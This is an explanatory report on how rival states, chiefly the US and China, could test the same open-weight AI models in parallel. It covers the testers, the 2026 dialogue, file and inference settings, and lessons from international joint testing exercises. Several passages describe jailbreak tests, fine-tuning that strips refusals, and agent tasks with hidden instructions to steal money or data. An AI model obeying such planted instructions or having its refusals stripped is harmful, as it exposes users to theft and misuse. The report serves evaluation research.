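# Independent testing of the same open-weight AI models by rival states

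## The proposal, the testers and why open weights matter

In parallel testing, two or more organisations evaluate the same artificial intelligence (AI) model separately and then compare results. Rival states could do this without opening their laboratories to each other, provided the model is open-weight. Weights are the parameters a model learns in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, stay with the developer, and outsiders can use the model only through a controlled service.

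For the United States and China, the scheme is still a loosely stated proposal. No American and Chinese testers are known to have agreed on a model, tested it in parallel and exchanged findings. A tester here is any organisation, governmental or not, that evaluates models it did not build. There are scattered national evaluations that happen to overlap on some models, and the two governments have had an official AI dialogue since September 2026.

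Under the scheme, one tester in Maryland and another in Beijing would each download the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run two kinds of test on their own machines. A capability test measures what the model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses or resists harmful use. The tester asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, first plainly and then in disguised form, and records how often the model complies. If the American tester reported 40 successes on 100 software intrusion tasks and the Chinese tester reported 55 on its own 100 tasks (both figures are invented), the gap could come from the tasks, the number of attempts each side allowed, the grading, a difference between the two copies of the model, or chance. Obtaining the model is easy, and most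 of the difficulty lies in telling these explanations apart.

Joint testing, which allied institutes have tried in several exercises, requires more of the participants at the start because they must agree on one protocol, with the same tasks, prompts and grading rules. That removes many causes of disagreement, but each side has to show the other its tasks, and good tasks on cyberattacks or biological weapons are themselves sensitive. A mistake in the shared protocol also affects everyone's results, so comparing them can't expose it. Testers who work in parallel keep their own tasks and methods, so one side's mistake need not affect the other's results, but those results are not directly comparable.

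Anyone can download published weights without asking for consent, but a Chinese tester who queried a closed model such as Mythos would send every question to Anthropic's servers, where the company could read the test. The tester could not verify which version of the model had answered, and the company could end the access at any time. The alternatives are to hand over the weights or admit foreign testers to a secure site, but there is little political support for either. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI cooperation in general, not tests, but a request for access to a closed American model would conflict with that position.

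### The testers and their mandates

The American government's tester is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 its web page was titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CAISI is still the more familiar name and still appears on the center's evaluations, including one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

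NIST assigns CAISI to run unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with private developers to do this. It also assesses "adversary" systems and checks them for back doors and covert foreign influence, so it needs no new authority to test a Chinese open-weight model. Its mandate also commits it to work for American dominance of international standards, so Chinese readers have some reason to be cautious about its reports.

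Britain's AI Security Institute is also a state research organisation, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It studies what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but has no power to block a release. For a US–China comparison, it is useful mainly as a third set of results. If British and American scores on the same model differ widely, rivalry is an unlikely cause, so a similar gap between American and Chinese scores looks less suspicious.

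Several Chinese organisations do this work, some closer to the state than others. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, describes its programme in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies register their products, CAICT evaluates them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes results. The 2026 round covers development platforms and AI smartphones as well as coding models, so only part of it tests models themselves. The programme is closer to product certification than to CAISI's reports on foreign systems.

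In July 2025 CAICT published evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family (Zhipu is now Z.ai). CAISI has also tested models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so Chinese open-weight models are the obvious common ground for the two testers. But an exchange limited to those models would cover only one country's products. A more practical obstacle is that CAICT anonymised most of the results in its November 2025 report, as Ding found, and a score without a model's name cannot be compared with another tester's.

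Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that evaluates advanced models for severe risks. It also trains the Intern series of models, so it counts as a tester only when it examines other developers' work. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, backed by the city government, combines safety research with evaluation. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing rather than a state body, publishes on AI safety in China and monitors the risks of leading models. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used Concordia's 2023 survey of the field as one of its sources for government documents. A foreign institute might find Concordia the easiest of these organisations to approach, but Concordia cannot commit the Chinese government to anything.

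China is not a member of the international network of AI institutes, which the United States and its partners launched in November 2024. It also did not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges there.

### The argument from open weights

Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist due to take up a post at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in The Wire China in June 2026 for cooperation on open-weight models. Their central premise is that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model, evaluate it and check it against a standard, so "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed".

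Loke and Casper also argue that cooperation serves both countries' interests. Washington wants open models to flourish as a source of innovation, Beijing wants them to flourish as part of its industrial strategy, and a serious incident with such a model would set off a public backlash in both countries. Borders do little to contain the risk. Hugging Face, the main Western platform for sharing models, is blocked in China, yet by their figure 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. They conclude that the two governments should set up a technical working group, which could later lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. They do not propose parallel testing, but their premise about verification supports it, because both sides can check a standard only if both can test.

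The premise holds up well for access to the model. A tester with the weights on its own machines can run held-out tests without showing anyone the questions, which are kept private so that no developer can train on them. It can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same files, whereas the developer of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it by then. It can also retrain the model to see what abilities this brings out.

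Everyone else has that last freedom too. Loke and Casper cite research in which people with limited computing power improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. A model that refuses every dangerous request when it is released may stop refusing after such changes. A good result on a safeguard test is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed model behind a monitored service, and capability tests matter more.

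Open weights let each side form its own view of the model, but they alone do not show whether the other side has tested competently and reported honestly. If CAISI announces that a Chinese model can help to plan an attack, a tester in Beijing can examine the same model, but it can repeat CAISI's test only if CAISI shares the tasks. Those are the tasks that a security-minded institute is least willing to share.

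The scheme also addresses only part of the problem. Loke and Casper say open models run a few months behind the closed frontier, so rival testers would be comparing results on abilities that were the most dangerous a few months earlier. They can also start only after a model is published, when nobody can recall the files. Their findings would still have some use, because they can warn both governments about abilities that are about to become cheap and widespread.

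The evidence on shared interests is thinner. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This suggests that testers in the two countries would worry about many of the same risks. But the team collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since rescinded one of the most prominent, Biden's executive order on AI. Loke also co-wrote the paper, so it is not a wholly independent check on her later article.

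Continued open release is not certain either. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, says on the Trivium China Podcast that roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, and that openness has become a geopolitical position for China. She thinks a major security incident could reverse that position, and that China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests it would end open release rather than share what had happened. Testers would keep the files they had already downloaded but would have no new ones to compare.

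### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. They later held talks on AI in Geneva and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

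The first session took place in the United States in September, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry said it fell under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Relations were poor at the time. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of campaigns to copy American models by training on their output. Beijing called the charge groundless. The six firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, whose models any parallel test would probably include.

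Days later Xi paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced another exchange for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on AI-related risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes American and Chinese statements that use almost the same wording, and neither quoted passage mentions testing.

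Bessent put testing on the stated agenda. In remarks on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was an American expectation about sharing methods, which officials can do without testing the same model. He was also referring to tests before release, but a foreign tester can start on an open-weight model only once it is public. On the Chinese side of the discussion, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly suggested, in the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue next cover developers' duties before they release a system.

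Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent stressed their understanding that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that even this understanding did not appear in a written statement. Neither account mentions testing models.

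The dialogue was to take place separately. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report of 21 November, gave the date as 27 November, and on the 24th Caixin still described the round as forthcoming. No public account of the meeting is known, so it is unclear whether the delegations met that day and whether they discussed Bessent's item on testing.

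## Making sure that everyone tests the same model

Two testers who download the same weights can still test different systems. A weights file is only a long list of numbers. To get an answer from it, a tester has to decide how precisely to store those numbers, how to format the question, how the model picks each word, how long its reasoning may run, and which software and chips do the arithmetic. When Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the software in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, one small DeepSeek model's score on the same school mathematics problems ranged from 62 to 78 percent. If an American and a Chinese tester had reported those two scores, each side would have had some reason to doubt the other's honesty.

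An appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the center ran the model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, rather than using Z.ai's service or any other host. It warns that tests on those services may give different results, especially for safeguards.

### The file and its precision

Two testers can check whether they hold the same file by comparing cryptographic hashes, which reveals nothing about their tests. Each tester runs a standard algorithm such as SHA-256 on its own copy to calculate a short string of characters from the whole file. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with a matching SHA-256 hash.

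Comparing hashes is worthwhile because a tester in Beijing, where Hugging Face is blocked, would probably download from a domestic site. Altered copies also circulate under familiar names. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines compressed copies in public registries that do not work at all. The hashes should also cover the small files that come with the weights, because these control how the software formats and splits up text, and developers sometimes correct them after release. CAISI's report names the model and the download site but gives no hash, so another tester cannot be certain of having the same files. A matching hash identifies a file on a disk but does not prove that the tester ran it.

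Testers also need to agree on precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. The uncompressed GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits, while a quantized version called FP8 uses 8, which halves the memory needed but rounds every weight more coarsely. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai itself appears to serve that version to its users. A Chinese tester could just as reasonably choose 16 bits to see the model at its best, and the two would then be testing different versions. Agreeing on "full precision" would not settle the choice for every model. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes a native 4-bit format, so a 16-bit copy of that model would be converted from the 4-bit original.

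CAISI's check, described below, suggests that 8-bit rounding lowered GLM-5.2's scores only a little on two public tests. Coarser rounding is easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports attempts to tell, from a model's answers alone, whether a 4-bit version had replaced a 16-bit one. Every type of probe detected the substitution in a model with 4 billion parameters, but with smaller models success depended on the probe. One tester could therefore often check another's stated precision without access to its machines.

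### Templates and prompts

A model works properly only when its input has the layout used in training, with special markers showing where each message begins and ends. The chat template puts the input in this layout. Pape and colleagues applied each model's template themselves, but Ollama, one of the programs they tested, added an extra marker at the start of the text. Removing it raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the school mathematics problems by 8 points.

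Many developers also recommend a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. On the French government's site for comparing models, open-weight models at first ran without system prompts while proprietary ones usually had them, according to *compar:IA* (2026). That may have put the open models at a disadvantage, and one of them needed its own prompt to perform comparably.

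For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10 percent lower. This drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on any of the same tests. CAISI does not explain the effect, but the prompt may have helped the model reason better or made its final answers easier for the grading software to find.

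### Sampling and reasoning

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, and a setting called top-p limits the choice to the more likely tokens. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and finds that they differ in prompt wording and use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch, a research organisation that runs such tests itself, varied the wording and temperature on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs with unchanged settings, so the changes may have made no real difference here.

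Limits on answer length can lower scores far more. In the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the school mathematics problems. The model scored 93 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, but 52 percent with a limit of 256, because the software cut off more than half the answers before they finished. When Verma switched on the reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking first, the reasoning used up all 256 tokens and the score fell to 8 percent.

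A serious tester is unlikely to set such a low limit on purpose, but it may not know the limit that actually applies. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off earlier than they advertised. On one host, the reasoning-effort setting never reached gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the developer's recommended settings and maximum thinking.

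### Software and chips

The inference engine is the program that uses a model's weights to generate text. Some of the largest gaps that Pape and colleagues found came from engines' default settings. Ollama, for instance, penalised repeated words by default, and switching this off raised the small DeepSeek model's score by 12 points. Testers can correct such defaults once they know about them.

Other differences remain. Most of the engines save time by reusing calculations from earlier prompts, which changes the order of the arithmetic. Turning this off changed one GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points. In safeguard tests, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, differed by 8.9 points between engines.

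These effects varied widely. Qwen3 4B's scores on the school mathematics problems stayed within 0.4 points on every engine, and the ranking of the five models rarely changed. Two testers using different engines might therefore get different scores but still agree on which model is stronger, unless the models are close. The models in the study had at most 30 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2, so its figures show what can happen but shouldn't be used to correct GLM-5.2's scores.

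The same model can give different answers on different chips because computers round after each addition. If a machine kept only three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 would give 1.00 when added from left to right, but 1.01 if it added the two small numbers first. A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type and number of chips and on how many questions they process together. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and a long chain of reasoning may then differ from that point on.

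Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's scores vary with the hardware and batch size used to run it. They ran the same small DeepSeek model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, at temperature zero, where many people expect identical answers. With a common 16-bit format, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic the variation disappeared, but memory use and running time doubled. For a large model, repeating the test is more practical. When the team sampled answers at random and averaged 64 attempts per problem, the standard deviation between set-ups fell to about 0.4 points.

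American export controls and Chinese industrial policy make it likely that some Chinese testers will use Huawei chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared Huawei's Ascend 910 with several Nvidia GPUs on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Token probabilities varied between repeated runs by similar amounts on all the chips, so Huawei's does not appear to be noisier. This does not show whether a Huawei system and an Nvidia system would give the same answers on average. Also, if a tester's chip could not handle FP8, the tester would have to convert FP8 weights and would no longer have the same file as the other testers.

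### Hosted services

Running a large model is expensive. The smallest recommended installation for Moonshot's Kimi K2 with long inputs takes 16 data-centre GPUs, according to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). A small institute may prefer to pay a hosting company for access, but Epoch AI found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in open models' scores. On its chart of 15 hosts, described by The Decoder, Z.ai's older GLM-4.6 scored about 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond with the best host and below 40 percent with the worst. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of that gap reflects unreliable service.

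*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a less extreme comparison by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which most hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3 percent on AIME 2025, while Amazon scored 80 percent.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts may quantize or retrain a model, rewrite prompts or add safety filters. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that hosts do not fully disclose quantization and changes of model. Some services also route each query to a different host, and Higton, Tucker and Barrie show in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that setting the temperature to zero does not then make results reproducible. These differences between hosts are an even greater problem for safeguard tests, because a refusal might come from the host's filter rather than the model.

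### Reproducing a known score

Because errors can occur in so many places, a tester needs a way to check the whole set-up at once. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 and reproduced the scores Z.ai had published. A badly wrong template or a low token limit would probably have produced different scores. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) repeated only GPQA-Diamond.

The method depends on honest and well-specified reference scores. Epoch AI found no significant difference between developers' published GPQA scores and its own for any of the top models it checked. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot publishes reference scores with the exact temperature, top-p and token limit so that others can check their installations.

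The check is coarse, though. GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score had a margin of plus or minus 2 points, so a fault that lowered the score by a point or two could easily pass. Some faults may hardly affect this kind of test. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from a trusted reference. The departures were barely related to GPQA-Diamond scores, but occasional severe departures coincided with lower success on Terminal-Bench, which consists of long computer tasks. Seven hosts are too few to establish the pattern. If it holds, a set-up could pass CAISI's check and still understate a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

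Z.ai published no results of its own on cyberattacks or safeguards, so CAISI had no known score to reproduce in the areas where a US–China comparison would matter most. Two testers could partly fill this gap, without revealing any sensitive tasks, by running the same harmless prompts and comparing the probabilities their systems assign to the next token. Small differences would be normal, but a wrong template or much lower numerical precision should produce larger ones.

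### Released, hosted or modified

The testers also have to agree on which version of the model to test. Most customers use a hosted service with filters. Anyone who downloads the model gets it as released, without added filters, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in that form. Testers could also choose a version that someone has modified after release to make it more capable or less likely to refuse requests. CAISI tested no such version, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

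Z.ai has since endorsed a harsher test than the one CAISI gave its model. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which advises developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through further training.

Their argument starts with the developer losing control of a model after releasing it openly. The developer's only remaining safeguard is the safety training inside the weights, and even innocent customisation sometimes weakens it. The release also reaches every kind of user at once. Ordinary users need no special skill to get a modified version, because a professional team can make one and publish it for anyone to run.

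A test of the released model can therefore miss dangerous abilities. A refusal to discuss a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could provide useful information about it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards widens as models grow, which would make refusals less informative for larger models. They also ask developers to compare the model with existing tools, since an ability that is cheap and available elsewhere adds little risk.

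The argument is convincing for risk assessment, but modified versions make a poor basis for comparing testers, because each result would depend on the tester's skill, data and computing power as well as on the model. If one side's version solved more tasks and the grading was sound, the higher score would be the better estimate of the worst case, because someone would have achieved it. The modified file would be dangerous, so rivals should not exchange it. They could exchange a general statement of the effort involved and the file's hash, which would let a tester show later which file it had used.

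Staged releases also make it harder to ensure that everyone tests the same version. According to the framework, Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Early test results might apply to different files from the ones the public later downloads. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in training, architecture, tools or form of release.

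### A specification both testers could sign

For self-hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the exact model file and precision, the hardware, the sampling settings, how the template is handled and any optimisations. The specification below adds the choice of object and the checks discussed above. Each side can still keep its tasks secret and use its own chips. The last column shows how much of the specification CAISI's public report on GLM-5.2 already covers.

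| Item | What both testers agree to | GLM-5.2 as CAISI ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model as released, without added filters; separate results for any modified version | Released model, no added filters |
| Files | The developer's own files, with the download date and a SHA-256 hash of each | Hugging Face download; no hash in the report |
| Precision | One named version | FP8 |
| Prompts | The template in the hashed files, and the full text of any system prompt or general instruction | Recommended system prompt; Z.ai's prompt for mathematics |
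| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, any penalties and the number of attempts per task | Developer's temperature and top-p |
| Reasoning | The same mode and token limit, plus the share of answers cut off | Maximum thinking; developer's token limit |
| Software | Name and version of the engine, and every optional setting | No engine named |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, batch size and arithmetic precision | H200, B200 and B300 GPUs |
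| Check | Two published scores reproduced, and token probabilities compared on shared harmless prompts | GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 reproduced |
| Changes | A new hash means a new model and a new test | No stated rule |

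## How settings, languages and graders change a score

Two testers who sign that specification and load identical files still have to decide what to ask the model, how long it may work and what counts as a right answer. They implement most of these decisions in the harness, the software that gives the model tasks and tools and records its answers. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each answer passes.

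The best evidence on how much settings, languages and graders change a score comes from three joint exercises by the international network of AI institutes. The institutes wanted to learn about testing more than about the models, so they published a good deal about the difficulties they had with it.

### The three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the pilot in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Full reports on the other two exercises followed. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2025 and again in January 2026, describes tests of safeguards in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents, which are models that plan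 and use tools over many steps.

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Listed participants | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | The same nine as in the multilingual exercise |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One closed and one open-weight model for leakage and fraud; two open-weight models for cybersecurity |
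| Tests | School mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), general knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU) | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks | Leakage of sensitive data and fraud in nine languages; two sets of hacking tasks |
| Who ran the tests | All three institutes, except that only the US ran MMMLU | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for leakage and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

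The United States helped lead the pilot, but neither later report lists it as a participant. Its only visible contribution to the agent exercise was code that CAISI had written, which the testers used to run one set of hacking tasks.

### Prompts and answer parsing

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their scores were the furthest apart, at 96.4 and 89.9 percent. The British score was 94.8 percent.

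The two teams had used identical prompts. They shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to different token limits on the model's reasoning and to output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the text. If the right answer is 42 and the model ends with "she pays $42.00 in all", a strict parser may find no match and mark the problem wrong. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 1.6 points.

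The teams deliberately used different setups for SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit by combining precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). If the correct answer is "May 1945" and the model writes "8 May 1945", two of its three words match, so precision is two thirds, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions and did not let it reason, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 respectively. The American team let the model reason, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them for this test, and the model scored 82.7.

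Testers use the term elicitation for such effort, which includes anything they do with prompts, tools, attempts or extra training to get a model to show its full ability. The American figure is the best of the three estimates of what Llama could do on this test, since the model produced those answers. But some of the gain may have come from matching the format that the F1 score rewards, and an instruction to answer in as few words as possible could raise that score without the model reading any better. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that a range of scores from several prompting strategies described the model more fully than a single score. Its members also discussed registering their methods in advance.

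The pilot used two harnesses, Moonshot and Inspect, to find out how well such toolkits work together. The network did not publish separate scores for each, so the pilot does not show how much the choice of harness alone affected scores.

A harness can change the prompt a model receives as well as the answer it gives. In the multilingual exercise, each jailbreak prompt consisted of a protective instruction, such as an order to keep a password secret, and an attempt to override it. The protective instruction would normally go in the system prompt, but Singapore's set-up joined the two parts into a single message. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this made it less clear which instruction should take priority. Another tester who used the same public prompts but kept the two parts separate could get a different score.

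### Token budgets, tools and attempts

Testers have much more to decide when the model works as an agent, as it does in the hacking tasks. Each task hides a string of characters, called a flag. The agent can find it only by, for example, breaking into a program or decoding a file. Intercode has 79 such tasks and Cybench has 40 harder ones. The British, European and Australian testers began with a common set-up for two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, set the temperature to 0.7, and gave the agent tools for running system commands and Python programs. Each team then varied different settings.

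Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no further successes. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of its failed Cybench tasks, but Seah and colleagues found that it often repeated the same action or restated a plan that had already failed. They also rescored the finished runs, counting only successes that came within a smaller limit. At 150,000 tokens, the success rate on Cybench barely reached 5 percent, roughly half of what the models eventually achieved.

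The 2.5 million figure is not a general standard, because these models solved only about a tenth of Cybench even with that budget. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may keep gaining from larger budgets. They suggest that testers find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model before setting the limit.

Removing one of the two main tools lowered success only slightly. The agents worked around this, for instance by running system commands from inside a Python program. But working around a missing Python tool raised token use on Intercode 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tight token limit, removing the tool could have lowered success much more, so testers should not compare token budgets without also comparing tools.

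Extra prompting helped on SQuAD2.0 but not on Intercode. When the testers told the agents to reason more explicitly, Model E's average on Intercode fell from 67.5 to 62 percent. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example, Model F's fell from 56.5 to 50.8 percent. The report's main statistical analysis, which covered all the variations together, found no significant effect of prompts, but with only two alternative prompts and wide margins of error, it could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

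Model E's average score on Intercode was about 39 percent lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55, while Model F's hardly changed. Model F's settings also included a top-p limit, which may have kept the higher temperature from lowering its score. The full report's closing recommendations instead name Model F as the model sensitive to temperature. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), repeats this, but the detailed results support the version given here.

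Some tasks were faulty. One Intercode prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, which both agents failed every time, an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, and a stronger agent might have got round the problems. Still, every tester who used the same faulty task would have understated the models' ability in the same way.

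The number of attempts can change a result even more, because testers count attempts differently. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks on every attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report about 30 percent. Another tester allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of failing all five is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so this tester will report about 83 percent. If the model instead always solves 30 of the tasks and never solves the other 70, both testers will report 30 percent. Converting a one-attempt score into a five-attempt score therefore requires the results for each task.

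Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. All of these tasks would have counted as solved if one success in ten attempts had been enough. The right measure depends on the risk. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked will try again, so the best of several attempts is more relevant for hacking. For an agent that handles a customer's bank transfer once, the average matters more. The uncertainty in the average fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so measuring it did not take many repeats.

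### Languages and translation

An American tester would probably write most of its tasks in English, and a Chinese tester would probably write many in Mandarin. In the pilot, the American team found that Llama scored higher on MMMLU in English than in any of the other 13 languages, and much higher than in Yoruba or Swahili. The team gave its worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, which may have widened the gap.

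For the multilingual exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. Human annotators then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and safe. Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. The results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result.

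The differences between languages were much larger on jailbreaks than in these averages. In tests by Japan's team, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Against the other model, the figures were 33 and 23 percent. Among cases where the model's answers in Korean and English differed in content, South Korea's team found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. On privacy, however, the acceptability rate in English was about 8 points below that of the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

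Translation can also change a prompt's meaning. In one prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. Another was a request for the word "Hello" in Spanish, but the translator had changed "Hello" to the Malay "Helo", and the model refused to translate it because it was not an English word. Canada's team translated some prompts into Telugu from an English version of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the English would have carried over. The models also often answered in the wrong language, and one replied in English to more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts.

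A model may look safer in a language it understands poorly. In one French prompt, the developer told the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, and the user asked for help with a coded sentence about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded the sentence as a question about the world's largest country, so its answer counted as acceptable. In the agent exercise, both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's annotators concluded that the agents were simply worse at following Farsi instructions and using the tools. The annotators expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A safeguard score in a language the model handles poorly is therefore hard to interpret without a capability score in the same language.

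For the leakage and fraud tests, Singapore ran 156 tasks per language with simulated tools, such as a fake email or banking service. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read hid an instruction to steal money or data. A third kind was innocent but vague, so a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person. The larger closed model passed 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller open-weight model passed 14 to 35 percent. Since a pass could mean refusing, ignoring a hidden instruction or completing a job safely, the overall rate mixed caution with competence. France's team advised reading the results separately for each type of task.

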